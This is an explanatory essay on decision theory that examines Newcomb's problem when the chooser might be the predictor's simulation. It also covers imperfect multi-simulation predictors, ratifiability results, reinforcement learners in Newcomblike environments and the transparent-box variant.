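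When Aaronson announced a later lecture on the subject, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated chooser would find in the box. Another asked why the predictor would not end the simulation once it had the simulated chooser's decision. If it does, no simulated chooser ever sees inside the box, so a chooser who finds a million dollars there can be fairly confident that she is real, but only after she has chosen.

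Another reader of Aaronson's 2005 post, Jeff Erickson, joked that he would assume he was the simulation and take one box, so that the real Erickson could take both. That would be the best outcome, worth $1,001,000. Aaronson replied that the real person is in the same position and will also take one box. The simulation and the real person cannot coordinate on different choices, because neither knows which one he is.

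If someone reliably told the real chooser that she was real, her credence in being simulated would drop to zero, and under CDT she should take both boxes. This would remove the uncertainty the argument relies on. But if the predictor expects her to receive this message, it must also give the message to the simulation, where it is false, to forecast her reaction. Since she would then receive the message in either case, it is no evidence about which case she is in, however honest the messenger seems, and her credence stays at 1/2.

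If the predictor did not anticipate the message, the chooser learns something from it. The simulated chooser heard nothing and took one box, so the opaque box is full, and the real chooser can take both boxes and get all the money. But the predictor has then made a mistake, and it could not stay nearly perfect if this happened often. For cases in between, let f be the probability that a simulation would hear the message, and suppose that the real chooser always hears it. Starting from even odds, her credence in being simulated after hearing it is f/(1 + f), which is below 1/1001 only when f is less than 1/1000. A follower of CDT who hears that she is real should therefore switch to taking both boxes only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that a simulated chooser would not have heard the same. A similar doubt arises when the chooser can see that the opaque box is full, since the predictor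 might show a full box to a simulation.

### Whether near-perfect prediction requires a simulation

Neal says that only simulation could predict people nearly perfectly, by which he means with an accuracy of about 0.9999. Some people's choices depend on whether they happen to remember a particular thing, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation, and general patterns from other people cannot capture that. In 2006 he put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. Nozick ruled out backward causation, so someone who wants the problem taken seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how the predictor could be that accurate without simulation.

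Wolfgang, a reader of Aaronson's post, objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, so simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on any feeling or childhood memory. Another reader replied that people's limited powers of thought keep them from drawing on just anything. Aaronson then claimed only that the predictor must capture the choice and whatever it might be sensitive to. He thought this would still amount to a second instance of you at the moment of choosing.

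Neal's claim is probably right for a chooser who counts letters in childhood memories. But many people made up their minds about Newcomb's problem long ago, and the predictor could forecast their choices by asking a friend. How accurate this method can be depends on how many people are undecided. If, without a simulation, a share u of choosers can be predicted no better than by a coin toss and everyone else can be predicted perfectly, the best possible accuracy is 1 − u/2. Reaching 0.9999 would require that no more than 2 people in 10,000 be undecided. The share looks much higher among philosophers, since about 30 per cent of those in the 2020 survey chose neither answer, though some of them may not have known the problem well. Neal's claim is therefore plausible for an accuracy of 0.9999, and much less so for 0.99. The difference matters because, as another of Aaronson's readers pointed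 out, a record of several hundred correct predictions supports an accuracy of about 99 per cent but cannot establish 99.9.

Wolfgang's second objection was that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it. It could then fill the box without simulating anyone, and everyone would do better by taking both boxes. Aaronson jokingly conceded that a predictor can't rest on its laurels. But someone who follows Wolfgang's advice no longer acts on the famous solution, so the predictor would also have to know who had followed that advice and who had then changed their minds again. The argument that the predictor needs a simulation therefore applies again to people who keep revising their view.

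It is unclear whether anyone could build such a predictor. In classical physics, it could measure the chooser with unlimited precision and calculate what she would do, either by running the simulation faster than real time or, as Neal suggests, by placing her in a strong gravitational field to slow her down. Quantum mechanics forbids perfectly copying an unknown state, but it is not known whether human choices depend only on coarser features of the brain that the predictor could measure without disturbing them. Neal guesses that a conscious being quite similar to the chooser is possible in principle, but that for some people this being would often choose differently from them.

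### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

Neal's conditions require participants to be confident that they know the set-up, including that the predictor fills the boxes before they choose. A chooser who might be a simulation cannot be confident of that. Neal grants that this may count as violating the condition, and says that Newcomb's problem with nearly perfect prediction would then be impossible. If the case is allowed, he thinks the chooser should usually take one box.

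Some readers of the forum post objected that a theory that recommends one-boxing here is no longer CDT, because it lets a choice affect an earlier prediction. Neal replies that the simulated choice comes before the prediction and causes it in the ordinary way, while the real choice has no effect on it. Another reply in the thread compares the chooser to someone who knows she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Such uncertainty about one's place in the world is common, and CDT handles it in other cases.

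So the theory is still CDT, but the problem has changed, because the chooser is no longer sure that the box is already full or empty. Where the simulation argument applies, EDT and CDT agree, so Neal accepts that the case cannot help decide between them. But he concludes that if a predictor must run a simulation to be almost never wrong, the appeal of one-boxing against such a predictor does not support EDT over CDT. This depends on the claim that such accuracy requires a simulation, which is open to doubt when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, and many people would still happily one-box at that level.

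*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) creates a similar uncertainty without a simulation. About half the time, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the choice, as usual. Otherwise, it waits to see what the chooser does and fills the box only if she takes it alone. If the problem included nothing else, CDT would recommend taking one box. Compared with taking both, this gains $999,000 if the predictor is waiting and loses $1,000 if it has already acted, for an average gain of $499,000. This is $500 less than in Neal's case, because a chooser whom the predictor is watching has to give up the thousand herself to get the million, whereas a simulated chooser's act doesn't affect whether the real person takes the thousand.

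Bostrom then adds a Metapredictor, with an excellent record of predicting both the predictor and the chooser. The Metapredictor tells the chooser that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and the predictor has already moved. An evidential reasoner takes one box and collects the million. For a follower of CDT, neither choice is ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best once she is confident of making it. If she expects to take both boxes, she should believe that the predictor will move after her, and so she should take one. If she expects to take one, she should believe that the money is already in place or absent, and so she should take both. If the Metapredictor is never wrong, she is indifferent only when she gives herself a one in a thousand chance of taking both boxes.

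Neal's chooser avoids the circle because he assumes that her decision tells her nothing about whether she is real. Her credence that she is simulated is 1/2 whichever choice she makes, so one-boxing still looks best after she has settled on it. A different predictor could bring the circle back. Suppose it simulates only people whose past suggests that they will take both boxes, and fills the box for everyone else. A chooser inclined to take both would then have reason to think that she might be simulated, and so to take one. If she became sure enough that she was the kind of person who takes one box, her credence in being simulated could fall below 1/1001, and CDT would again recommend taking both.

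## A predictor that runs several imperfect simulations

A predictor that cannot measure a brain exactly can still simulate it by guessing at some details. One way is to add randomness to the simulation, run it several times and predict the majority choice. Neal works through the case of three simulations, with a chooser who knows the procedure. In his example, the real chooser and the simulations differ only because the chooser randomises on purpose, not because one of them was distracted or changed its mind about decision theory. Each takes one box with the same probability p, independently of the others.

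### Three simulations and a vote

A majority of the simulations take one box if all three do or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. The probability that the predictor fills the box is therefore

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

and the real chooser can expect to win

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p) dollars.

As p rises, this amount changes at the rate 6,000,000 × p(1 − p) − 1,000. The rate is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The larger of the two solutions, p ≈ 0.99983, gives the highest expected winnings, $1,000,000.08, which is eight cents more than she gets by always taking one box.

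Randomising helps because one simulation that takes both boxes cannot change the vote. If each copy takes both boxes with a small probability e, the real chooser gains 1,000 × e dollars on average. She loses the million only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e². At e = 1/6,000, her average gain is about 17 cents and her average loss is about 8 cents. The advantage is larger when the prizes are closer together. With 10,000 dollars in the opaque box, the best p is about 0.983 and randomising is worth 8.43 dollars.

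Neal thinks that even a gain of eight cents refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always make the same choice. He suspects that this idea lies behind some arguments for one-boxing. The gain does refute the view that their acts must match, but someone who holds that the copies share a decision procedure can say that they share the probability p, and that the procedure should output 0.99983.

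### Nozick's rule against randomising

Nozick would not have allowed this strategy, because he stipulated in a note to his 1969 essay that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the chooser randomises. Neal objects that the rule has no motivation, since people commonly randomise in games and it would be just as odd to stipulate an empty box for anyone whose deliberation involved logarithms.

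Neal shows that randomising causes a difficulty. Suppose half of all choosers take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. If it predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, it is right for 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers. But a chooser who has just settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full. She then knows that the prediction will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both, so her act is no longer evidence about the box. Neal responds by weakening his condition on her beliefs, so that she need only think the prediction has probability R of being right before she knows how her randomising will turn out.

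Nozick's rule would also be hard for this predictor to apply. If a chooser randomises at the best probability, all three of her simulations take one box 99.95 per cent of the time, so their votes hardly ever distinguish her from someone who always takes one box. The predictor would have to look at how the simulations reached their decisions.

Neal's calculation also requires copies whose random choices are independent, so it matters how the chooser randomises. She might take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, which is effectively random to her until she does the sum. A good simulation has the same phone number and gets the same answer. All three simulations then make the same choice as the real chooser, and the eight cents disappear.

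### What a single copy should do

So far p has been a policy, judged from outside. A chooser in front of the boxes has to decide what to do as one of four copies, and she does not know which. Neal gives her a credence of 1/4 in being real and 3/4 in being a simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her 1,000 dollars. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and then it is worth a million to the real chooser. Her expected gain from taking one box is therefore

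(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000 = 1,500,000 × p(1 − p) − 250 dollars,

where p is how likely she thinks each of the other copies is to take one box.

This is zero at p ≈ 0.99983, the policy that was best from outside. A chooser who expects every copy to follow that policy has nothing to gain from changing her own act. Neal adds that the policy is stable, because two-boxing looks better if the chooser considers a slightly higher p, and one-boxing looks better if she considers a slightly lower one.

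But the formula also implies that two-boxing is ratifiable as well, a conclusion Neal does not draw. At p = 0 it gives −250 dollars. If a chooser expects the other copies to take both boxes, then even if she is a simulation she will be outvoted two to one, so one-boxing can only cost the real chooser 1,000 dollars. The table gives the result for five policies.

| Probability of one-boxing | Real chooser's expected winnings | One copy's gain from taking one box | Ratifiable? |
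|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 dollars | −250 dollars | Yes |
| about 0.00017 | 999.92 dollars | 0 dollars | Yes, but unstable |
| 0.5 | 500,500 dollars | 374,750 dollars | No |
| about 0.99983 | 1,000,000.08 dollars | 0 dollars | Yes |
| 1 | 1,000,000 dollars | −250 dollars | No |

Neal concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. Here, however, it gives an answer only after the chooser has formed a belief about what her other copies will do. With a single simulation, one-boxing gained 499,500 dollars whatever the other copy did. With three simulations, there are four copies, counting the real chooser. If they all expect the others to two-box, each will reason correctly by CDT's standards and take both boxes, and the real chooser will leave with 1,000 dollars.

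If she thinks of the others as choosing separately, this outcome is unlikely, because it requires her to think that each of them takes one box with a probability below about 1 in 6,000. But if she is certain that they will all do the same thing and has no idea what it will be, she expects the other two simulations never to disagree. Her vote then never matters, and she should take both boxes even though she thinks it 50 per cent likely that all the others take one. This is not a strange belief about copies of a single person. Neal's claim that uncertainty about the others' probabilities makes no difference if it is symmetrical and centred on her own holds only if she is uncertain about each copy separately.

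EDT can avoid the problem more easily if choosing p itself counts as an act. On Neal's assumptions, settling on p is evidence that the other copies have settled on the same p. A follower of EDT who compares policies in this way will take p = 0 as evidence that she will receive 1,000 dollars and p = 0.99983 as evidence that she will receive a million. A follower of CDT cannot count that evidence in favour of a policy, because no copy's choice causes the others' choices.

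### When CDT permits the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far self-locating beliefs can bring CDT into line with the ex ante optimal policy when nobody has literally simulated the agent. They call a policy ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest causal expected value, assuming the agent follows the policy everywhere else. A *dependant* is anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a similar-minded twin. A dependence function gives the dependant's behaviour for each policy the agent might have. In Neal's example, this function is the formula for q.

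They build on a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer for problems in which every dependant is an exact copy of the agent. The agent uses generalised thirding, which sets its credence in being at a given decision point to the expected number of times a copy reaches that point, divided by the expected total number of decisions that copies make. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when the ex ante expected payoff does not slope upward at that policy in the direction of any act. The slope may be zero, so even a policy at a minimum of the expected payoff can be ratifiable.

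Neal's example, which has four copies, fits this result. One copy's gain from taking one box, 1,500,000 × p(1 − p) − 250, is exactly a quarter of the rate at which the expected winnings change with p. A follower of CDT is therefore like a hill climber in fog, who stops wherever the ground does not slope up. She may stop at the highest point, but she may also stop at p = 0, where the only way forward slopes down at first, or at p ≈ 0.00017, the flat bottom of a dip.

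Halfing and thirding agree here because there are always four copies. They can differ if the predictor stops as soon as two simulations agree. There are then 3 + 2p(1 − p) copies on average, and a thirder's credence in being the real chooser is 1 divided by that number. Stopping early does not change the majority vote, so the best policy stays the same, and thirding still makes it ratifiable.

**Simulation models.** In the first of their three simulation-based approaches, Cooper and colleagues look for a set of imagined simulations that reproduces the dependence exactly. Their example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other (defect) or keep quiet (cooperate). Theodora decides twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she keeps quiet both times.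 Dorothea gets 2 units of utility for defecting, plus 3 if Theodora cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will keep quiet on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

The formula describes what Theodora would do if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Although the story involves no simulations, Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea. Thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 in being one of the simulations.

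If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her vote matters when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises the chance that Theodora keeps quiet on that occasion by 2/3, and this is worth 3 if Theodora also keeps quiet on the other occasion. Her gain from cooperating is

(6/7) × 4F(p)p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2.

CDT permits three policies here. Dorothea can cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the ex ante optimal policy and has an expected utility of about 2.19. She can defect for certain, which has an expected utility of about 2.08. Or she can cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy of all, with an expected utility of about 1.68. CDT gives her no reason to prefer the optimal policy to the other two.

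The general theorem has the same form. If a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's acts can reproduce every dependence function, CDT permits exactly those policies at which the ex ante expected payoff has no upward slope toward any act. These always include the optimal policies, but they also include Dorothea's worst policy, because the slope there is zero. Samples can reproduce a dependence function if and only if it is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts that can be written without negative coefficients. Dorothea's F meets this condition despite its minus sign, because it can be rewritten in terms of p and 1 − p.

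A predictor that filled the box with probability 4p(1 − p) would fail the test. It leaves the box empty when the chooser is certain to take both boxes, so it would also have to leave the box empty whenever every sample two-boxed. At p = 1/2, every sample will sometimes two-box, but the formula requires the box to be full every time.

The second approach covers any continuous dependence function. The agent imagines a series of models with more and more simulations, which get increasingly close to the true dependence. CDT permits some policy in each model such that the series of policies approaches the set of optimal ones. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a series of models with enough small wiggles can make almost any policy the limit. Cooper and colleagues point out that an optimal policy is special because it is a limit for every such series.

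In the third approach, the imagined simulations only have to reproduce the effect of small changes to the policy the agent expects to follow. This is possible exactly when the dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope at every policy. The theorem about slopes then holds again.

**Generalised generalised thirding.** The fourth approach drops the imagined simulations. It describes how each dependant's behaviour changes when the agent's policy shifts slightly toward an act, using a transformation for the behaviour the dependant moves toward and a weight for how fast it moves. The agent's credence in being a particular dependant is proportional to that dependant's weight times the expected number of times it acts. If the agent is that dependant, it assumes that the transformation turns its choice into behaviour.

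Take the predictor that is right three times in four, which fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. (This worked case uses the method of Cooper and colleagues but is not theirs.) We can give the prediction and the real chooser a weight of 1 each. The chooser's credence in being the prediction is then 1/2, and if she is the prediction, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75. Her gain is

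0.5 × 500,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 249,500 dollars.

In the earlier model of this predictor, with a coin and one possible simulation, a thirder had a credence of 1/3 in being simulated, and her gain was about 332,667 dollars. The beliefs differ but favour the same act at every p. When every dependence function is differentiable, CDT with generalised generalised thirding permits exactly the policies that pass the same test of slopes, whichever valid weights the agent uses.

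Sometimes CDT permits only the optimal policy. In another version of the twins' story, a drug may confuse Dorothea, and Theodora keeps quiet on each occasion with probability √(0.1 + 0.8p). No finite number of simulations can reproduce a square root exactly, but the function is differentiable, so the last two approaches apply. Dorothea's expected utility is 2.1 + 0.8p, which increases all the way to p = 1, so CDT permits her only to cooperate with certainty.

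Because the modeller can choose the weights, it is doubtful that these credences are beliefs about who one is. Even with literal simulations, a modeller can add another that the predictor ignores. In Neal's example, this would lower the chooser's credence in being real from 1/4 to 1/5 without changing what she should do. If there is a fact about how many copies exist, at most one of these credences can fit it. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, and their theorems show that such beliefs exist. But someone who doubts that a twin or a calculation could be her still needs an independent reason to hold those beliefs.

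There are also problems in which no reasonable beliefs make the optimal policy ratifiable. This can happen when a dependence function jumps, so that a tiny change of policy has a large effect. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem whose only optimal policy is not ratifiable under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest requirements. First, an agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and think that, if it is that copy, choosing an act makes the copy more likely to take that act than choosing any other act would. Second, it must give no credence to being in a situation that its policy rules out. Nozick's rule against randomising creates a jump of this kind at p = 1, so the positive theorems do not cover it.

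The other requirement is that copies randomise independently. Suppose an agent may pay 1 dollar to take one of two boxes, or take neither for free. A predictor has simulated the agent and put 3 dollars in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and the simulation can flip separate coins, picking a box at random earns 50 cents on average. But if the agent can randomise only by adding up the digits of its phone number, its choice will always match the simulation's. Any box it takes will then be empty, and the best policy is to take neither. Yet whatever the agent believes about the simulation, it will think that one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding 3 dollars, so if it follows CDT it will pay, as long as it gives some credence to being real.

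### A learner that never asks whether it is simulated

An agent could also learn to one-box or two-box through trial and error, without any beliefs about copies. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study reinforcement learning agents that estimate the reward for each act, update these estimates from the rewards they receive, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The environment may respond to the agent's policy as well as to its act. In one of their examples, a self-driving car does well to drive cautiously on any given day, but other drivers cut it off once they know that it is always cautious.

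In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 when filled and the other prize is worth 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box. The agent's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take one box.

The learner moves away from that policy. Suppose it currently takes one box nine times in ten. One-boxing then earns it 9 on average and two-boxing earns it 14, because the predictor responds to the learner's general policy rather than to each individual choice. The learner raises its estimate for two-boxing and takes both boxes more often. The box is then full less often, so both estimates fall. But the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 higher, and the learner's average reward drops from 9.5 toward 5.

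Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, any policy such a learner converges to is *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that it selects only acts with the highest expected reward for an agent with that policy. The first condition is that in the long run the learner chooses only acts with the highest estimates. The second is that if its policy converges, its estimates become correct for that policy. Three standard learning rules meet the second condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner keeps trying every act, and it adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate. In their Newcomb problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time.

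A follower of CDT who thinks she might be the simulation reaches the opposite result here. If she gives even odds to being the simulation, taking one box gains her 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, whatever p is, so always one-boxing is her only ratifiable policy. She and the learner both reach a policy that looks best once adopted. They differ because she counts the chance that her choice determines the prediction, while the learner only compares the rewards that follow its acts.

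If the learner stops trying some acts, the theorem still requires the acts it keeps taking to earn equal rewards, but the acts it has given up may earn more. Any policy of always doing the same thing meets this weaker condition. The learner might therefore settle on one-boxing because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would earn, and it would then be better off for having explored less.

A learner may also never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted its choice. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to pick each city with probability one half. A learner cannot converge to this policy if it takes the act with the highest estimated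 value except in a shrinking share of trials, where it chooses at random.

They also construct a game with three acts in which even a learner that shifts its probabilities gradually almost surely fails to converge. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. Their plot of the learning process shows that a learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. In some problems, even the long-run frequency with which the learner takes each act never converges.

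The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor forecasts. In most versions it forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem. At 90 per cent accuracy and the usual prizes, one-boxing would earn a learner far more on average, so it would learn to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an earlier experiment in which standard learners in a Newcomb task also came to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for artificial agents, which can at least act pseudo-randomly while their source code reveals the probabilities they use.

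To find the best policy in that version, a learner would have to notice that its rewards depend on its own tendencies. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and propose measuring how well agents self-reflect by running them through a set of these environments.

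*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that avoids the trap by scoring whole policies. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward among the possibilities it takes seriously, then picks the policy with the highest such score. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold 10 dollars and the other holds 1, and the predictor reads the agent's policy with some accuracy. The agent chooses optimally, taking one box when the accuracy is above 0.55 and both when it is below. But the programmers gave it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Any agent that compared the expected payoffs of whole policies would have done the same. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent could discover from its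 rewards alone that the predictor is reading its policy.

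## A predictor that lets the chooser see both boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The chooser sees 1,000 dollars in one box and either a million or nothing in the other, and may take both boxes or only the second. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, finds an early form of this problem in the work of the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In their version, the chooser takes the contents of an opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the thousand as well.

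Under the usual rule, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 if she sees both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares use this rule, as does *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023).

CDT and EDT are both usually said to recommend taking both boxes here. CDT's recommendation is the same as in the standard problem, since the chooser still can't control what the boxes contain. EDT's recommendation changes because her act was evidence about a box she couldn't see into, and now she can see into it. If she sees a million, both theories value two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. A good predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory will nearly always find the second box empty.

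Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would therefore pay for a blindfold. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, she expects 990,000 dollars if she can't see into the box and 11,000 if she can, so the blindfold is worth up to 979,000 dollars to her. Paying to avoid the information is odd in the same way as refusing a free gene test, but it can cost her more. Greene adds that one-boxers like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and that followers of EDT now have to answer this question too.

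*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that if the predictor never errs, anyone who really sees a full box is certain to take only that box, so she has nothing left to decide. EDT cannot evaluate taking both boxes, because it would have to condition on an event with zero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by letting the predictor err one time in a hundred. Another way to avoid it is to let the chooser suspect that she is a simulation, because the box she sees may then differ from the real one.

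### Four policies and an incomplete rule

Because the chooser looks before she chooses, her policy has to cover two cases, a full box and an empty one. Dawn Drescher's EA Forum post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* (2022) lists the four possible policies. It calls someone who does what the box indicates a conformist, and someone who does the opposite a rebel.

| Policy | If the second box is full | If it is empty |
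|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Always take both | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Conformist: one box if full, both if empty | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Rebel: both if full, one box if empty | 1,001,000 dollars | 0 dollars |

The ordinary problem needs only one rule for the predictor, which is to fill the box if it predicts one-boxing. When the chooser sees both boxes, the problem must also specify whether the predictor fills the box for conformists and rebels. A conformist makes either prediction come true, so accuracy alone gives the predictor no reason to prefer one, while a rebel makes both predictions false.

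The usual rule does this by basing the prediction only on how the chooser would respond to a full box. A conformist gets the million. A rebel finds the box empty, leaves the thousand, and gets nothing. The predictor was not wrong about her, because it forecast what she would do with a full box and she never saw one. For the same reason, nobody can check its forecasts about people who find the box empty. They may protest that they would have left the thousand if the box had been full, but the predictor's record of success comes entirely from people who saw a full box.

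### What the predictor shows the simulated chooser

A predictor that applies this rule by simulation has to put something in the simulated box before it knows what the real one will contain. It shows the simulated chooser a million dollars. If she takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the real box empty, so the money she saw existed only in the simulation.

Dawn Drescher compares three schemes for the predictor. It can test both arrangements, simulating the chooser once with a full box and once with an empty one. It can test one arrangement, and then the other only if the simulated chooser did the opposite of what the box indicated. Or it can test only one arrangement. The first two schemes may identify the chooser as a rebel, and the first may also identify a conformist, so the predictor needs a default for these cases. Drescher finds an empty box the more natural default. The table gives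 the real chooser's winnings if the simulations are perfect and the default is an empty box.

| Policy | Both tested, or empty box tested first | Full box tested first, or alone | Empty box tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |
| Always take both | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Conformist | 1,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
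| Rebel | 0 dollars | 0 dollars | 1,001,000 dollars |

As the last column shows, a predictor that tests the rebel only with an empty box sees her leave the thousand, so it fills the real box and she takes everything. Filling the box by default would also reward rebels whenever the predictor used that default. Drescher suggests leaving both boxes empty for them instead. But a chooser who found both boxes empty could be sure that she was real, since the predictor never simulates that arrangement.

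### Her credence after she sees the million

If the predictor always tests both arrangements, there are three choosers: one simulated with a full box, one simulated with an empty box, and one real. Before she looks, the chooser should have a credence of 2/3 that she is simulated. This is Drescher's figure, and halfing and thirding both yield it because the number of choosers is fixed.

When she sees a million dollars, however, she learns something. She is not the simulation with the empty box, and she is the real chooser only if the real box is full. Let q be her credence, before looking, that the real box is full. Her credence in being simulated is now

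(1/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = 1/(1 + q).

So her credence is two thirds only if she had thought the real box equally likely to be full or empty. If she was sure that it was full, her credence is 1/2, and if she was sure that it was empty, her credence is 1. (A halfer who counts only choosers who see what she sees gets 1 − q/2, which also ranges from 1/2 to 1.) The same calculation gives the other entries below.

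| What the predictor tests | Credence in being simulated before looking | After seeing a full box | After seeing an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arrangements | 2/3 | 1/(1 + q) | 1/(2 − q) |
| Only a full box | 1/2 | 1/(1 + q) | 0 |
| Only an empty box | 1/2 | 0 | 1/(2 − q) |

Drescher saw that a chooser who knows her own leanings would not keep her credence in being simulated at two thirds. He worried that a committed one-boxer might take a full box as a sign that she was real, and then be tempted to take both. But if the predictor simulated her seeing a full box, her credence in being simulated cannot fall below 1/2, however committed she is. Under the usual rule, leaving the thousand costs her 1,000 dollars if she is real. If she is simulated, leaving it gains the real chooser at least 999,000 dollars, because she would otherwise find an empty box and could at best take the thousand.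 CDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever her credence in being simulated is above 1/1000.

EDT gives the same answer if she is confident that the simulation is accurate, because taking both boxes would then be evidence that she is the simulated chooser and that the real box will be empty. She can no longer infer from the million in front of her what the real person will receive.

Drescher concludes, with some hesitation, that both theories recommend one-boxing when the chooser is unsure whether she is simulated. That is right if the predictor simulates only a chooser who sees a full box. But it does not always hold for CDT if the predictor also simulates one who sees an empty box, and fills the box only if both leave the thousand. Suppose the simulated chooser who sees a million expects the other to take the thousand. Leaving the thousand then gains her nothing if she is simulated and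 costs her 1,000 dollars if she is real. CDT therefore permits the chooser to take both boxes whatever she sees, much as it permitted two-boxing when three simulations voted. Drescher hopes the agents will realise that copies in identical situations decide alike, but these two copies are in different situations.

The scheme that tests only an empty box reverses CDT's advice. A chooser who sees a million knows that she is real, so under CDT she should take both boxes. If she sees an empty box, she may well be the simulation, so she should leave the thousand. Following this advice in both cases makes her a rebel, which is the best policy under that scheme. CDT's advice depends on whether the predictor tested her response to what she sees.

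### Leaving money that is in plain view

Another argument for leaving the thousand does not require her to doubt that she is real. Gary Drescher (2006), a different author from Dawn Drescher, tries to show in *Good and Real* that genuine choice can exist in a mechanical, even deterministic, universe. On his account, a choosing machine reasons about what would happen if it took each possible action, although it will take only one. He calls this subjunctive reasoning. He defends one-boxing by arguing that a subjunctive relation between an act and a good outcome can be a reason to act even when the act does not cause the outcome. If she were to take the thousand, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would not be there. The visible presence of the million does not make this conditional false.

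Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the transparent problem to him, reach the same answer with FDT and supply the arithmetic. The chooser asks what follows if her procedure, given the sight of a full box, outputs one act or the other. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, and a chooser who takes the thousand whenever the second box is empty, the values are

One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars

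Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

Two-boxing comes out so low in this calculation because the second box is empty 99 times in 100 when the chooser takes both. But she can see that her second box is full. A defender of CDT or EDT will say that she should not average over cases she can see are not hers, and that she only has to decide whether she wants another 1,000 dollars. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who would leave the 1,000 dollars "insane".

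Greene traces the disagreement to what each side would vary in an experiment. If we fix the contents of the boxes and vary the act, whoever takes both gets 1,000 dollars more. If we instead give people different decision theories and let the predictor examine them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to leave with a million and the others with a thousand. Greene favours the second experiment. Its result is good evidence about which theory to hold before the predictor arrives, and a causal decision theorist can accept it. It is less clear why the result should guide someone who already has the million in front of her, unless the right theory for choosing an act has to be the one that earns the most when the predictor knows you hold it.

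Yudkowsky and Soares try to close this gap with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him 1,000 dollars on arrival. He can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy but cannot enforce payment. Once the passenger is safe in town, she gains nothing by paying, just as someone who has seen the million gains nothing by leaving the thousand. Yet many people think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer the two problems differently only because of how they are framed.

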